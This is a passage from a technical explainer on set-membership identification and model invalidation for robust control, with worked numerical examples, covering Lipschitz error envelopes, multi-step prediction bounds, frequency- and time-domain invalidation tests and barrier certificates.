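But a skipped measurement may still contain information. In the three-point example, the first measurement gives c = 2.3 and P = 0.25. At the second, the volume keeps falling as q increases, and in the limit the new strip replaces the old interval, leaving 1.65 to 2.15. At the third, ν² + g is 0.15, which is below ε² = 0.25, so the algorithm skips it. The result has a radius of 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the exact set, and depends only on the second measurement, which is redundant for the exact set. Ellipsoids are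 unnecessary for a single parameter, but the same loss occurs with more.

Tang and colleagues avoid this loss by processing all measurements together. They solve a sequence of increasingly large convex problems whose ellipsoids approach the smallest possible one. For long recordings, this required too much computation or became numerically unreliable, so they fixed the ellipsoid's shape from random samples of the feasible set and optimized only its position and size.

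A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of line segments, {c + Gz, |zᵢ| ≤ 1}, where each column of the matrix G is one segment. The parallelogram above is a zonotope with two segments. The image of a zonotope under a linear map is also a zonotope, and so is the sum of two zonotopes, which makes them convenient for computing reachable sets. Cutting one with a strip is harder, because the remaining piece usually isn't symmetric about a centre and so isn't a zonotope. For any vector h, the zonotope with centre c + h(y − φᵀc) and segments (I − hφᵀ)G and εh contains that piece, and a good choice of h keeps the excess small. Each measurement adds a segment, so the software has to merge segments from time to time, which enlarges the set further.

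### Noise in the regressor

The strips have straight edges only if the regressor is known exactly. In a dynamics model, the regressor often contains earlier outputs, which sensors also measure with noise. For example, in the model x(t) = a·x(t−1) + b·u(t), with x measured as y = x + e, both a and x(t−1) are unknown. Because the equation multiplies them, the feasible set is in general no longer convex.

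Casini, Garulli and Vicino (2013), in *Feasible parameter set approximation for linear models with bounded uncertain regressors*, replace each such product with a new variable constrained only by the ranges of its two factors. Linear programs then give an interval for each parameter, and repeating the procedure with the narrower ranges tightens the intervals. The final intervals are as tight as possible for models that use only one earlier output, but may be wider than necessary for models that use more.

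In *Set-membership Identification of LPV models with uncertain measurements of the time-varying parameter*, Cerone and Regruto let every entry of the regressor vary independently. This ignores that the same noisy output appears in several successive regressors, so the set is again larger than necessary. The constraints also depend on the signs of the parameters. For the six parameters in their simulated example, the method would need up to 768 linear programs if all signs were unknown and 12 if they were known.

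### How good can a single estimate be?

Engineers usually want one nominal model as well as the set. The *local error* of an estimate is its distance from the farthest member of the feasible set, which is the worst error still possible given the data. The *global error* of an estimation method is the worst error over all systems and all noise that the assumptions allow, so it does not depend on the data. The *central estimate*, which is the centre of the smallest ball containing the feasible set, achieves the smallest possible local error, called the *radius of information*.

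For the three-point example, three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | Local error | Global error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.95 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Half of the second output | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Least squares | 1.92 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

No method has a global error below 0.25 with these inputs. Halving the second output achieves this minimum but ignores two of the three measurements, so a method can have the lowest possible global error and still make poor use of the data.

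Least squares can also do much worse relative to the radius. If the three outputs had been 2.45, 4.4 and −1.45, only θ = 1.95 would have been feasible, so the radius of information would have been zero. Least squares would have given 2.12, an error of 0.17. Milanese and Taragna report more generally that, when errors are measured in the H∞ norm, no estimate that depends linearly on the data keeps its local error within a fixed multiple of the radius. Least squares is optimal if the total energy of the noise is limited, as Taragna shows, but generally not if the limit applies to each measurement.

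The central estimate can be hard to compute, and Milanese and Taragna state that no method for computing it was known in the H∞ setting. Any member of the feasible set is a reasonable substitute. Two members can be at most two radii apart, so the substitute's local error is at most twice the minimum.

### From the feasible set to a weight

Milanese and Taragna set the weight W for an additive model error, at each frequency, to the largest distance between the nominal model's response and that of any feasible system. A smaller weight would exclude a system that may be the real one.

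They make assumptions about the impulse response, the sequence of outputs h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on that follows a single brief input, rather than assuming that a few parameters describe the system. In one version, the impulse response has to decay at a known rate, |h_k| ≤ Lρᵏ with ρ below 1. The first n values are then the unknown parameters, and the rest change the frequency response by at most Lρⁿ/(1 − ρ). If L is 1 and ρ is 0.8, the values after the first 30 contribute at most 0.0062. Linear programs bound the weight from above and below, and the two bounds converge as n and the number of programs increase.

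The weight is valid if L, ρ and ε are correct. As with the delay, its discs can contain responses that no feasible system has.

### Predictions many steps ahead

As with the pendulum, small differences between models add up in simulation because each prediction is the starting point for the next. Suppose the state is multiplied by a at every step and the data are consistent with any a between 0.85 and 0.95. Starting from 1, the models' predictions differ by up to 0.1 after one step and by up to about 0.4 after ten. If the range were instead 0.93 to 1.01, some models in the set would predict a state that grows without limit, even if the real system were stable.

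Choosing the model with the best one-step predictions does not ensure accurate long simulations. In a simulated example by Lauricella and Fagiano, a model fitted to minimize one-step error had a typical error of 0.93 one step ahead and 1.94 in a long simulation. A model fitted to minimize simulation error had typical errors of 1.02 one step ahead and 0.58 in the long simulation.

Lauricella and Fagiano therefore set up a separate prediction formula for every horizon p. It expresses the output p steps ahead as a weighted sum of the last few measured outputs and of the inputs before and after them. With a provisional noise bound d, a linear program finds the smallest number λ_p for which some choice of weights satisfies

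|measured output − predicted output| ≤ λ_p + d

for all the data.

This also gives the true noise bound d₀. Even with the best weights, noise affects both the old outputs in the formula and the new output that the engineer compares with the prediction. In a stable linear system, the influence of the old outputs fades as p grows, but the noise in the new output remains. With enough data, λ_p therefore settles at d₀ − d, and adding it to the initial guess d gives d₀. In the simulated example, the three outputs had noise bounds of 1, 1 and 0.1. With initial guesses of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.07, λ_p settled at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.03.

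The theorem behind this assumes that the data eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of inputs, outputs and noise. Finite data make λ_p too small, so Lauricella and Fagiano multiply it by a safety factor, 1.2 in the example. They concede that nobody can know in a real application whether such a factor is larger than necessary. New data can reveal that a factor is too small by violating the bounds, as happened in the example with a factor of 1.

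Once the noise bound is right, λ_p falls towards zero as fast as the influence of the system's past decays. Fitting a curve Lρᵖ to λ_p estimates this decay rate, and the estimate adds constraints to the feasible set for each horizon. The guarantee requires the estimated ρ to be no lower than the true one. This condition narrowly failed in the example, where the estimate for models based on past outputs was 0.959 but the system's slowest oscillation shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.04), or 0.961, per step.

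For each horizon, the error bound is the largest disagreement between the chosen model and any feasible one over the recorded data, multiplied by a second safety factor, plus the enlarged λ_p. To cover all longer horizons, Lauricella and Fagiano apply the formula for some long horizon p̄ repeatedly. Let τ be the error bound at p̄, and let χ be an upper limit on the total weight of the old outputs in that formula. The next application starts from predictions instead of measurements, so

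new error ≤ τ + χ(old error + d).

If χ is below 1, the errors cannot build up indefinitely, and their long-run bound is (τ + χd)/(1 − χ). For the second output in the example, the estimated values give χ = 0.22 at 80 steps and 0.09 at 100. A model whose own multi-step weights stay within the decay limits up to such a horizon is guaranteed to be stable.

In one comparison at 12 steps, the method guaranteed a maximum error of 7.55, and the largest error on new data was 3.54. For the model fitted only to minimize simulation error, the corresponding figures were 13.9 and 8.85.

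Lauricella and Fagiano also tested the method on the roll rate of a small tethered aircraft, using 11,000 measurements taken at 50 per second. Their model was linear with a single state, although they describe the aircraft's turning dynamics as nonlinear. The estimated noise bound was 0.82 rad/s. The model's typical error was 0.05 rad/s one step ahead, but 0.23 rad/s in simulation. Independent sensor noise would affect both figures about equally, so most of the 0.82 probably comes from slower effects such as gusts or the nonlinear behaviour that the model omits. The procedure treats any part of the residual that does not fade at long horizons as noise, which includes model error if the system is not linear.

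## How can the error of a nonlinear or neural network model be bounded from data?

The strips and polytopes of linear set membership require a formula that is linear in its unknown parameters. For many nonlinear systems engineers do not know the formula, or it is too complicated to use. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, replaced it with a limit on how steeply the unknown function can change. They write the system as

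y = f(x) + d,

where y is the next output and x is the regressor, here made up of recent outputs and inputs. They assume that the slope of f (the length of its gradient) never exceeds γ in the region of interest, and that |d| never exceeds ε. They assume nothing about the form of f.

The usual alternative is to train a parametric model such as a neural network. Milanese and Novara object that finding a suitable type of model takes time, that training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and that no reliable method exists for measuring the resulting error from finite data. Their own method can provide such a measure for an already trained network.

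### Upper and lower envelopes

Suppose a measurement at x_k gives y_k. The true value f(x_k) is then at most y_k + ε. Between x_k and another point x, the function can rise by at most γ times the distance, so

f(x) ≤ y_k + ε + γ|x − x_k|.

Every measurement gives a limit of this kind, and the lowest one counts. The same argument works from below, which leads to two envelopes:

upper(x) = minimum over k of (y_k + ε + γ|x − x_k|)

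lower(x) = maximum over k of (y_k − ε − γ|x − x_k|).

These are the tightest bounds that follow from the assumptions and data. The upper envelope changes no faster than γ, and if the data are consistent with the assumptions, it stays within ε of every measurement. It therefore belongs to the feasible set once a tiny amount of smoothing removes its kinks. The same is true of the lower envelope.

The central estimate is simply the midpoint between the two, and its guaranteed error at each x is half the width of the interval.

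Sensor errors in the regressor also count towards d, so ε usually has to be larger than the error of the sensor alone.

### Applying the envelopes to the model error

If f is steep, the envelopes are far apart. In the pendulum example, gravity contributes −9.81 sin θ to the angular acceleration, so γ has to be at least 9.81. With one measurement every 10 degrees, an angle can be up to 5 degrees (0.087 radians) from the nearest one. At that distance, γ = 9.81 adds as much as 0.86 rad/s² to the uncertainty above and below the estimate.

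Milanese and Novara therefore recommend first fitting a model N by any method, then applying the envelopes to its residuals. The unknown function is now the model error e(x) = f(x) − N(x), and γ only has to limit the slope of e. For the pendulum model whose length is 5% too short, e is 0.52 sin θ. With γ = 0.52, the 0.86 rad/s² falls to 0.045 rad/s².

The real system then lies between N(x) + lower(x) and N(x) + upper(x). Mathiesen and colleagues computed this kind of error bound from a system's equations, but here it comes from measurements and can vary with the state. Novara's lecture slides, *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, list polynomials, neural networks and support vector machines as possible choices for N. Novara adds that a single limit on the slope of e allows the slope of f to differ from place to place, as long as it stays close to the slope of N.

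The envelopes are valid even if the engineer trained N on the same measurements, because the derivation holds for any function N. But overfitting does not narrow them. A network with enough parameters can pass through every measurement and swing widely between them. Its residuals are then zero, but the slope of e is large, so γ must be large too.

A small example shows how much depends on γ. Suppose the residuals are 0.1 at x = 0 and 0.3 at x = 1, and ε is 0.05. With γ = 0.5, the limits at x = 0.5 are

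upper: the smaller of 0.15 + 0.25 and 0.35 + 0.25, which is 0.40

lower: the larger of 0.05 − 0.25 and 0.25 − 0.25, which is 0.

The model error is therefore between 0 and 0.40. With γ = 0.1, both limits equal 0.20, so the model error appears to be exactly 0.20. In general, the width of the interval is γ − 0.1.

The two measurements rule out only values of γ below 0.1. The model error is at most 0.15 at the first point and at least 0.25 at the second, so it must rise by at least 0.1 between them, but it may rise as abruptly as γ permits. The measurements are equally consistent with a γ of 0.1, 0.5 or 5, so the width of the bound comes largely from an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The central estimate at x = 0.5 is 0.2 for every γ of at least 0.1, so its accuracy is not evidence that the bounds are right.

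Outside the data the interval widens quickly. At x = 3, with γ = 0.5, it already runs from −0.75 to 1.35.

### Choosing γ and ε

Two measurements rule out a pair of values for γ and ε if they differ by more than 2ε plus γ times the distance between their inputs. For each ε there is a smallest γ that passes this test. In the example it is 0.2 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.1. Milanese and Novara plot the smallest γ against ε and choose a pair from the region above the curve. Milanese and Taragna describe the same test for the measured frequency response of a linear system, with a limit on how fast the response changes with frequency.

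In the example, if ε is 0.1, the two residuals could be a constant model error of 0.2 plus noise, but if ε is 0, the whole difference between them is model error.

To choose a pair, Milanese and Novara take the constant part of ε from the accuracy of the sensor. For γ, they fit a preliminary neural network and choose a value near its steepest slope. If ε also has a part proportional to the output, they choose that part to minimize the simulation error on separate data. In *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019) first estimate γ, then find the smallest ε consistent with the data and multiply that ε by a safety factor slightly above 1.

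Neither procedure gives an upper bound on the steepest slope of the true function. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) shows that, for any two measurements, subtracting 2ε from the difference in outputs and dividing by the distance between inputs never gives a value above that slope. An estimate from such pairs can therefore err only by being too low, which is the dangerous direction. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that estimating an upper bound requires sampling every possible point, although a lower confidence bound is feasible.

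More data help slowly. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) contains a worst-case bound on the probability that n random samples miss the steepest slope by more than a margin δ. For an x with m components, it is

3 exp(−nκδ^(2m−1)),

where κ depends only on m. To halve δ at the same probability, the engineer needs twice as many samples in one dimension and 128 times as many in four.

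Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) prove in *Lipschitz Interpolation* that the central estimate converges to the true function as the measurements become dense when γ is also estimated from the data. With finite data, the worst-case guarantees still require a γ at least as large as the true slope.

Setting γ very high is safe but makes the method nearly useless, because the nearest measurement then determines both envelopes and the central estimate repeats its value. The title of *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) refers to this effect, where k-NN means prediction from the nearest neighbours.

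One rigorous way to obtain γ is to add a known limit on the slope of the system f to a limit on the slope of the network N, since the slope of e cannot exceed the sum of the two slopes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that, for a network with common activation functions such as tanh, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is an upper limit on its slope. But the sum is larger than the limit for the system alone, so using this γ loses the advantage of working with residuals.

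Physical knowledge about the error itself is more useful. If the pendulum's length is known to within 10% of the nominal 0.95 metres, then g/l differs from the model's value by at most 1.15, so γ = 1.15 is safe. This assumes that the pendulum, like the model, has no friction.

### A water heater and a simulated spring

Milanese and Novara tried the method on a volume of water with an electric heater. They recorded temperature and control voltage every 3 seconds, for 3,000 readings. They used the first 2,000 to build the models and the last 1,000 to test them in simulation. The regressor contained two recent temperatures and two earlier voltages.

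A neural network with eight hidden neurons had a maximum slope of 2.5, so they set γ to 2.7 for the system as a whole. They then fitted a second network to the residuals of the first. Its maximum slope was 0.06, so they set γ to 0.07 for the model error. The two values of γ apply to differently scaled regressors, but in common units the limit fell by a factor of at least 38 in every direction.

| Model | Typical simulation error (°C) |
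|---|---|
| Central estimate of the whole system | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.80 |
| Neural network plus central estimate of its error | 0.70 |

These figures measure the models' accuracy and do not test the bounds. For the model error, the noise bound was 0.5 degrees, the accuracy of the sensor, plus 85% of the residual itself. This bound is loose enough that any residual of up to 3.3 degrees could be pure noise. The 85% came from the search for the smallest simulation error.

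In another experiment the true function was available, because the data came from a simulated mass on a spring:

next y = 1.8y − 0.82y′ + 0.0024 sin y′ + 0.047 tanh(3u).

The nominal model was linear, 1.8y − 0.81y′ + 0.06u, where y′ is the previous position and u is the force. Milanese and Novara chose γ = 0.0024 and ε = 0.08 for its error. The corrected model had a typical simulation error of 0.091, compared with 0.299 and 0.262 for two neural networks.

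However, the published equations imply that both assumptions were wrong. At u = 0, the model error changes with the force at a rate of 3 × 0.047 − 0.06 = 0.081, more than thirty times the chosen γ. Measurement noise of up to 0.025 enters d through the new output and the two previous ones, so d can reach about 0.025 × (1 + 1.8 + 0.82) = 0.09. The true system was therefore outside the feasible set, so the envelopes were not guaranteed to contain it. The central estimate still gave the best of the three models.

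In a third experiment, on a simulated car suspension, the correction barely reduced the error, from 0.66 for the network alone to 0.65. Milanese and Novara suggest that a negligible correction confirms that the network was flexible enough and well trained. Another possible reason for the small improvement here is that the regressor had 16 components, so most of the region was far from any of the 7,680 measurements used for estimation.

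### Why the data requirement grows with dimension

At a distance r from the nearest measurement, the interval between the envelopes can be as wide as 2ε + 2γr. If the slope limit may contribute at most η on either side, every point in the region has to be within r = η/γ of a measurement. In other words, balls of radius r around the measurements have to cover the region. Their number is at least the volume of the region divided by the volume of one ball. For a cube with sides of length 1 and r = 0.1, this gives:

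| Components of x | Measurements needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 4 | about 2,000 |
| 6 | about 190,000 |
| 12 | about 750 billion |

A rigid body such as a drone usually has twelve states, not counting its inputs. At 100 measurements per second, collecting 750 billion measurements would take more than 200 years.

The count grows as (γ/η)ⁿ for n components, so halving the tolerance η with twelve components multiplies it by 4,096. A good nominal model reduces the count by lowering γ. For the water heater, with four components, a γ 38 times lower reduces the count by a factor of about two million, provided that the lower γ is correct.

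This sample count is for the whole cube, but many systems visit only a small part of it. If an engineer can show that the state stays in that part, the samples only need to cover that part. Far fewer samples are also needed to make the average error small. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) shows that when points are drawn from a standard Gaussian, the number of samples needed for a given average accuracy grows at most polynomially with the dimension. But a reachability proof needs an error bound at every state the system might reach, including states that are rare in the data.

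### Known features in place of a slope limit

A stronger assumption about the form of f can remove the need to cover the region. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, consider systems of the form

next state = Θφ(x, u) + w,

where x is now the state, u the input, w the noise and Θ a matrix of unknown parameters. Their guarantees rest on the following assumptions:

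- The engineer knows the feature functions φ. They are linearly independent and real-analytic, which means that near every point a convergent power series reproduces them.
- The noise and the random part of the input are bounded, have zero mean and are independent of each other and over time. Neither is confined to a set of zero volume, such as a few discrete values.
- Noise and inputs of this size keep the state bounded, either without control or with a known real-analytic controller.
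- For the set-membership result, the engineer also knows the exact noise bound, and the noise comes arbitrarily close to it with positive probability.

The feasible set for Θ is then an intersection of strips, as in the linear case. For uniform or truncated Gaussian noise, the set's diameter shrinks roughly as 1/T with the number of samples T, with high probability. The error of least squares shrinks more slowly, as 1/√T.

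The proof uses the fact that a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Random noise therefore keeps moving the state to places where any given combination of the features is non-zero, so the data carry information about every parameter. Musavi and colleagues show with a counterexample that smoothness alone is not enough. One feature in their example is zero for states up to 4 and rises smoothly above 4, but noise and input together never push the state above 3, so that feature's parameter cannot be estimated from any amount of data.

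In a simulated pendulum with two unknown parameters, the feasible set took about 3,500 samples to shrink to a relative width of 0.0001. Least squares took about 160,000 to reach an error of that size and stay below it. The set-membership computation took 187 seconds, compared with 12 for least squares.

The theory covers neural networks whose hidden layers use the smooth activation function GELU, provided that training adjusts only the last layer. The hidden layers then supply the features φ. The theorem assumes that some choice of last-layer weights reproduces the real system exactly, apart from noise. This is a strong assumption for a trained network because it rules out the model error that the envelopes are meant to bound.

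Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, also assume known features, but they do without a hard limit on the noise. Its values must be independent, with zero mean, a known covariance and a distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. For a single output with the noise scaled to a variance of 1, their set contains every parameter vector whose mean squared residual over N samples is at most

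(1 + κ/√N)².

The constant κ depends on the noise distribution and on the chosen probability that the set contains the true parameters. If the data excite all the features, the guaranteed radius of the set shrinks as N^(-1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Their theorem also describes what happens if the assumed covariance is wrong. If it is too small, the set eventually becomes empty, which alerts the engineer. If it is too large, the set may never shrink to a single point. Model error that the features cannot represent also raises the mean squared residual, so overestimating the noise variance can hide that error.

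## What can an experiment show about an uncertainty model?

An empty feasible set means that at least one assumption is wrong. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, turned this kind of check into a test for the uncertainty models of robust control, which allow for both noise and model error. They published the full theory three years later.

The engineer starts with a finished uncertainty model and the record of an experiment. In a simple case, the model is

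y = Pu + WΔu + Nw.

Here u and y are the recorded input and output, and P, W and Δ have the same meaning as in the additive description of model error. The weight N scales the disturbance w, whose energy is at most 1. The engineer then has to settle one question:

*Do an allowed Δ and an allowed w exist that together reproduce y exactly?*

"Exactly" still allows for measurement noise, because w includes it. If no such pair exists, the experiment has invalidated the uncertainty model.

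If a pair does exist, the engineer has learned much less, because a correct model must be able to reproduce every record the system can produce. Reproducing one record is necessary but not sufficient, and a later experiment may still refute the model. Smith and Doyle titled their 1992 paper *Model Validation* but call the term misleading, since "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". They add that the Δ and w which explain the data need not correspond to anything in the physical system.

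One advantage of the test over most identification theory is that it requires no assumptions about the physical system. All the assumptions are part of the model, and the experiment tests them together.

Other authors use the vocabulary differently. Milanese and Taragna call prior assumptions "validated" when the feasible set is not empty, although they note that future data may invalidate them. Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, prefer to say that the data corroborate the model. Both terms mean only that no experiment so far has contradicted the model.

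### A fourth measurement

In the earlier example with y = θu + e and |e| ≤ 0.5, three measurements left a feasible set for θ from 1.8 to 2.1, which validated the assumptions in Milanese and Taragna's sense. Suppose a fourth measurement gives y = 7.0 at u = 3. This measurement allows only values of θ from 2.17 to 2.5, so the feasible set is now empty.

A short calculation proves that no θ fits all the measurements. The third measurement requires 2.1 − θ ≥ 0 and the fourth requires 3θ − 6.5 ≥ 0. If both held, three times the first expression plus the second would be at least zero, but it equals −0.2 for every θ. Anyone can check this proof without repeating the search for θ. Similar proofs work for much more complicated models.

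The proof does not show which assumption is wrong. The noise bound may be too low, the sensor may have failed once, or the output may not be proportional to u. If the engineer raises the noise bound to 0.55, the feasible set contains only the value 2.15. Keeping the old noise bound and allowing a model error of up to 0.034|u| would also make the set nonempty, and the four measurements are consistent with either repair. In both cases, θ lies outside the range from 1.8 to 2.1 that the engineer had considered validated. A controller designed only for that range would have had no guarantee for any of the remaining values.

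The value 0.55 is more informative than the emptiness of the set alone because it measures how far the noise assumption is from fitting the data. Milanese and Taragna describe a linear program that computes this smallest noise bound for models whose impulse response decays at a known rate. The data do not contradict the assumptions if the computed bound is no larger than the assumed one.

### One frequency at a time

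Smith and Doyle worked with signals in the frequency domain, where the problem splits into one small problem per frequency. In the simple model above, the residual at a given frequency is r = y − Pu. The model error can account for up to |W||u| of it, and the disturbance has to account for the rest. The least possible disturbance is therefore

|w| = (|r| − |W||u|)/|N|,

or zero if the model error suffices. The engineer squares these values and adds them up over all frequencies. If the sum exceeds the energy budget of 1, no allowed pair exists.

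Here is an example with |u| = 1 and |N| = 1 at three frequencies, scaled so that their energies simply add:

| Frequency | Size of residual | Permitted model error | Least disturbance | Its energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| High | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The total is 1.17, so the data invalidate the model. No single frequency would have been enough, because each disturbance is below 1.

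When Δ has several blocks or sits inside a feedback loop, simple subtraction no longer gives the least disturbance. Smith and Doyle showed that the calculation closely resembles that of the structured singular value μ, but is restricted to signals that agree with the recorded u and y. The problem is convex under mild conditions if Δ has one or two blocks. For more blocks, software can compute a lower bound on the least disturbance, and the model is invalid if this bound exceeds the budget.

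The test can also miss an invalid model, because it does not check causality. If the disturbance stays within the budget, the computer has found a suitable value of Δ at each frequency, but these values may not belong to any causal system, meaning one that cannot respond before its input arrives. Suppose the input is 0 at the first instant and 1 at the second, while the residual is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. The two signals have the same magnitude at every frequency, so a Δ of size 1 explains the data. But no causal Δ of any size could have produced this residual, because it came before the input. Smith and Doyle acknowledge this gap, which cannot make the test reject a valid model.

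They also call their assumptions very restrictive for experiment design, because they require frequency-domain measurements and disturbances of limited total energy. They took these assumptions from robust control, and they see the difficulty of finding experiments that satisfy them as an argument for control design methods with more realistic assumptions about signals.

In his thesis, Smith applied the theory to a laboratory process control experiment, following the typical steps of identifying a robust control model for real equipment. He used the experiment to explore the limits of such models in describing a physical system. He published the application separately in *Model validation for robust control* (1995).

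A simulation can show whether the explanation the computer finds is the true one, which a laboratory experiment can't. In *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation*, Waszak and Andrisani (1999) simulated two 0.45 kg masses connected to each other and to fixed supports by springs and dampers. The system vibrates at two natural frequencies, about 18 and 32 rad/s. The nominal model left out the faster vibration, and two parameters describing the damping and frequency of the slower one were each wrong by 0.1. The uncertainty model allowed errors in both parameters as well as an additive error. The simulation had no noise. At each frequency, the computer looked for the smallest combination of errors that reproduced the response.

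The parameter errors were about 0.1 near 18 rad/s. They were far smaller at other frequencies, where a modest additive error explained the response with less total uncertainty. But a constant parameter must have the same error at every frequency. The separate calculations did not enforce this, just as they do not enforce causality.

Waszak and Andrisani then fixed the parameter errors at a series of trial values and computed how much additive error was still needed. The additive error, summed over frequency, was smallest at a trial value of 0.1, the true error. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because there was no noise and the uncertainty model had exactly the right structure.

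### Conditions in the time domain

Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation*, closed the causality gap by working with the recorded samples directly. Suppose a causal, linear Δ with gain at most γ has to turn the inputs u₁, …, u_T into the residuals r₁, …, r_T, and that there is no noise for now. If Δ may change over time, it exists exactly when

r₁² + … + rᵢ² ≤ γ²(u₁² + … + uᵢ²) for every i from 1 to T.

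The condition is necessary. The first i residuals depend only on the first i inputs, so they would be the same if the input stopped after sample i. Their energy can therefore be at most γ² times the energy of those i inputs.

To see that the condition is also sufficient, one can construct a suitable Δ with a single number s as its memory. Let sᵢ² be the difference between the right and left sides of the inequality, with s₀ = 0. Then at every step

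sᵢ² + rᵢ² = sᵢ₋₁² + γ²uᵢ².

The pairs (sᵢ₋₁, γuᵢ) and (sᵢ, rᵢ) therefore have the same length, so some rotation of the plane turns the first into the second. Applying these rotations in sequence defines a causal linear system that produces the recorded residuals. Rotations preserve length, so for any other input the output energy is still at most γ² times the input energy.

Now take the inputs (1, 0.5) and the residuals (0.4, 0.6). The first condition requires γ ≥ 0.4. The second requires

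γ ≥ √(0.4² + 0.6²)/√(1² + 0.5²) = 0.645.

Any bound below 0.645 is refuted, and 0.645 itself is not.

If Δ has to be time-invariant, the data contain more information. A time-invariant system that turns u into r also turns a delayed copy of u into a delayed copy of r, and the same holds for weighted sums of such copies. One experiment therefore stands for many. To write this down, put the delayed copies side by side as the columns of a matrix:

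U = [1, 0; 0.5, 1] and R = [0.4, 0; 0.6, 0.4].

For any list of weights x, the input Ux must produce the output Rx. The limit on the gain requires ‖Rx‖ ≤ γ‖Ux‖ for every x, which is the matrix inequality

γ²UᵀU − RᵀR ≥ 0.

A classical interpolation theorem due to Carathéodory guarantees the converse: if the inequality holds, a causal time-invariant Δ with gain at most γ exists.

In the example, the first residual determines the immediate response of Δ, which is 0.4. The second residual is 0.6. The immediate response to the second input contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the delayed response to the first input must be 0.4. For a time-invariant Δ, the smallest permissible γ is therefore the largest singular value of [0.4, 0; 0.4, 0.4], which is 0.647. For the time-varying Δ, γ can be as small as 0.645 because the immediate response can drop from 0.4 to 0.347 at the second step.

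The difference is tiny here but can be large. With inputs (1, 1) and residuals (1, −1), a time-varying Δ needs a gain of only 1, while a time-invariant Δ needs 2.41. Allowing time variation without a physical reason can make a model much harder to refute.

The example also shows that a frequency-domain test on a short record can reject a bound that the data allow. If the engineer assumes that the inputs and residuals are zero after the two recorded samples, the ratio of residual to input at frequency zero is 1.0/1.5 = 0.667. A bound of 0.65 would then fail, although the two recorded residuals are compatible with it. The failure comes from assuming that the later residuals were zero, which nobody had measured.

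With noise e, the residuals that Δ has to explain become r − e. The computer looks for values of e within the noise bound that satisfy the conditions. For the time-varying Δ, each condition is convex in e. For the time-invariant Δ, one can rewrite the matrix inequality as

[γ²UᵀU, (R − E)ᵀ; R − E, I] ≥ 0,

where E contains the delayed copies of the noise. The unknown noise now enters linearly, so standard software can solve this problem too. If each residual in the example may contain noise of up to 0.1, the smallest unrefuted bound falls to about 0.52 for either kind of Δ.

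### Several errors, or errors inside a loop

These conditions are easy to check because the engineer knows the input to Δ. In the linear fractional form, however, the input to one block can depend on unmeasured noise and on the unmeasured outputs of other blocks. For the pendulum with an uncertain length, the input to δ is the true angle, which the sensor measures with noise. Unknown quantities then appear on both sides of the inequality, and the set of possible explanations is generally no longer convex.

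Smith and Dullerud report that Toker and Chen proved that the general problem is NP-hard for certain structures of this kind. Like the hardness result for the real structured singular value, this is a worst-case result.

Smith and Dullerud therefore look for proofs of invalidity, like the one for the four measurements, without insisting on finding every such proof. They collect all unknown signals in a list ξ and write each requirement as a quadratic function Gᵢ(ξ) that has to be at least zero. One of them, G₀, has to be strictly positive. Suppose the computer finds non-negative multipliers τᵢ such that

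G₀(ξ) + τ₁G₁(ξ) + τ₂G₂(ξ) + … ≤ 0 for every ξ.

Then no ξ can meet all the requirements, because any ξ that did would make the sum positive. Finding the multipliers is a convex problem. In the four-point example, they were 3 and 1.

If the computer finds no multipliers, the model may still be invalid. An exception is a single block with causal, time-varying errors, for which *Model validation for nonlinear feedback systems* (2000) gives an exact test. With several blocks, the same test can only prove invalidity. It needs just one multiplier per block, and its matrices grow in proportion to the length of the record.

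The same framework can include more detailed assumptions about noise. A bound on the size of the noise allows it to have the same sign at every sample, although few sensors behave this way. Smith and Dullerud show how to require that the noise be nearly uncorrelated with time-shifted copies of itself, which is also a set of quadratic inequalities. A steady drift can then no longer be attributed to noise, so the data can refute more models.

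Smith and Doyle suggested two further uses for such tests. An engineer who has merged several blocks into one covering block can check the simplified model against data. Repeated tests on a running plant can also reveal faults. If the disturbance or model error needed to explain the measurements grows slowly, a component may be wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean something has broken.

### Nonlinear models

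One way to test a nonlinear model with uncertain parameters is to simulate it many times and check whether any run matches the data. Anderson and Papachristodoulou (2009), in *On validation and invalidation of biological models*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and is inconclusive, because even if every run misses the data, some untried combination of parameters and initial states might match them.

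Prajna, in *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation* (2003), found a way to rule out all combinations at once, and published a journal version in 2006. Suppose measurements place the state in a set X₁ at time t₁ and in a set X₂ at a later time t₂. The model is

rate of change of x = f(x, p),

with unknown parameters p from a given set. A *barrier certificate* is a function B(x, p, t) with two properties:

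- Along every solution of the model, B never increases.
- For every allowed p, B is larger at each point of X₂ at time t₂ than at any point of X₁ at time t₁.

B would have to increase along any solution that passed through both sets, so if such a function exists, the model cannot have produced the measurements.

One of Prajna's examples is the model

rate of change of x = −px³, with p between 0.5 and 2.

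Suppose x was between 0.85 and 0.95 at time 0 and between 0.55 and 0.65 at time 4. For this model, the function

B = t − 1/x²

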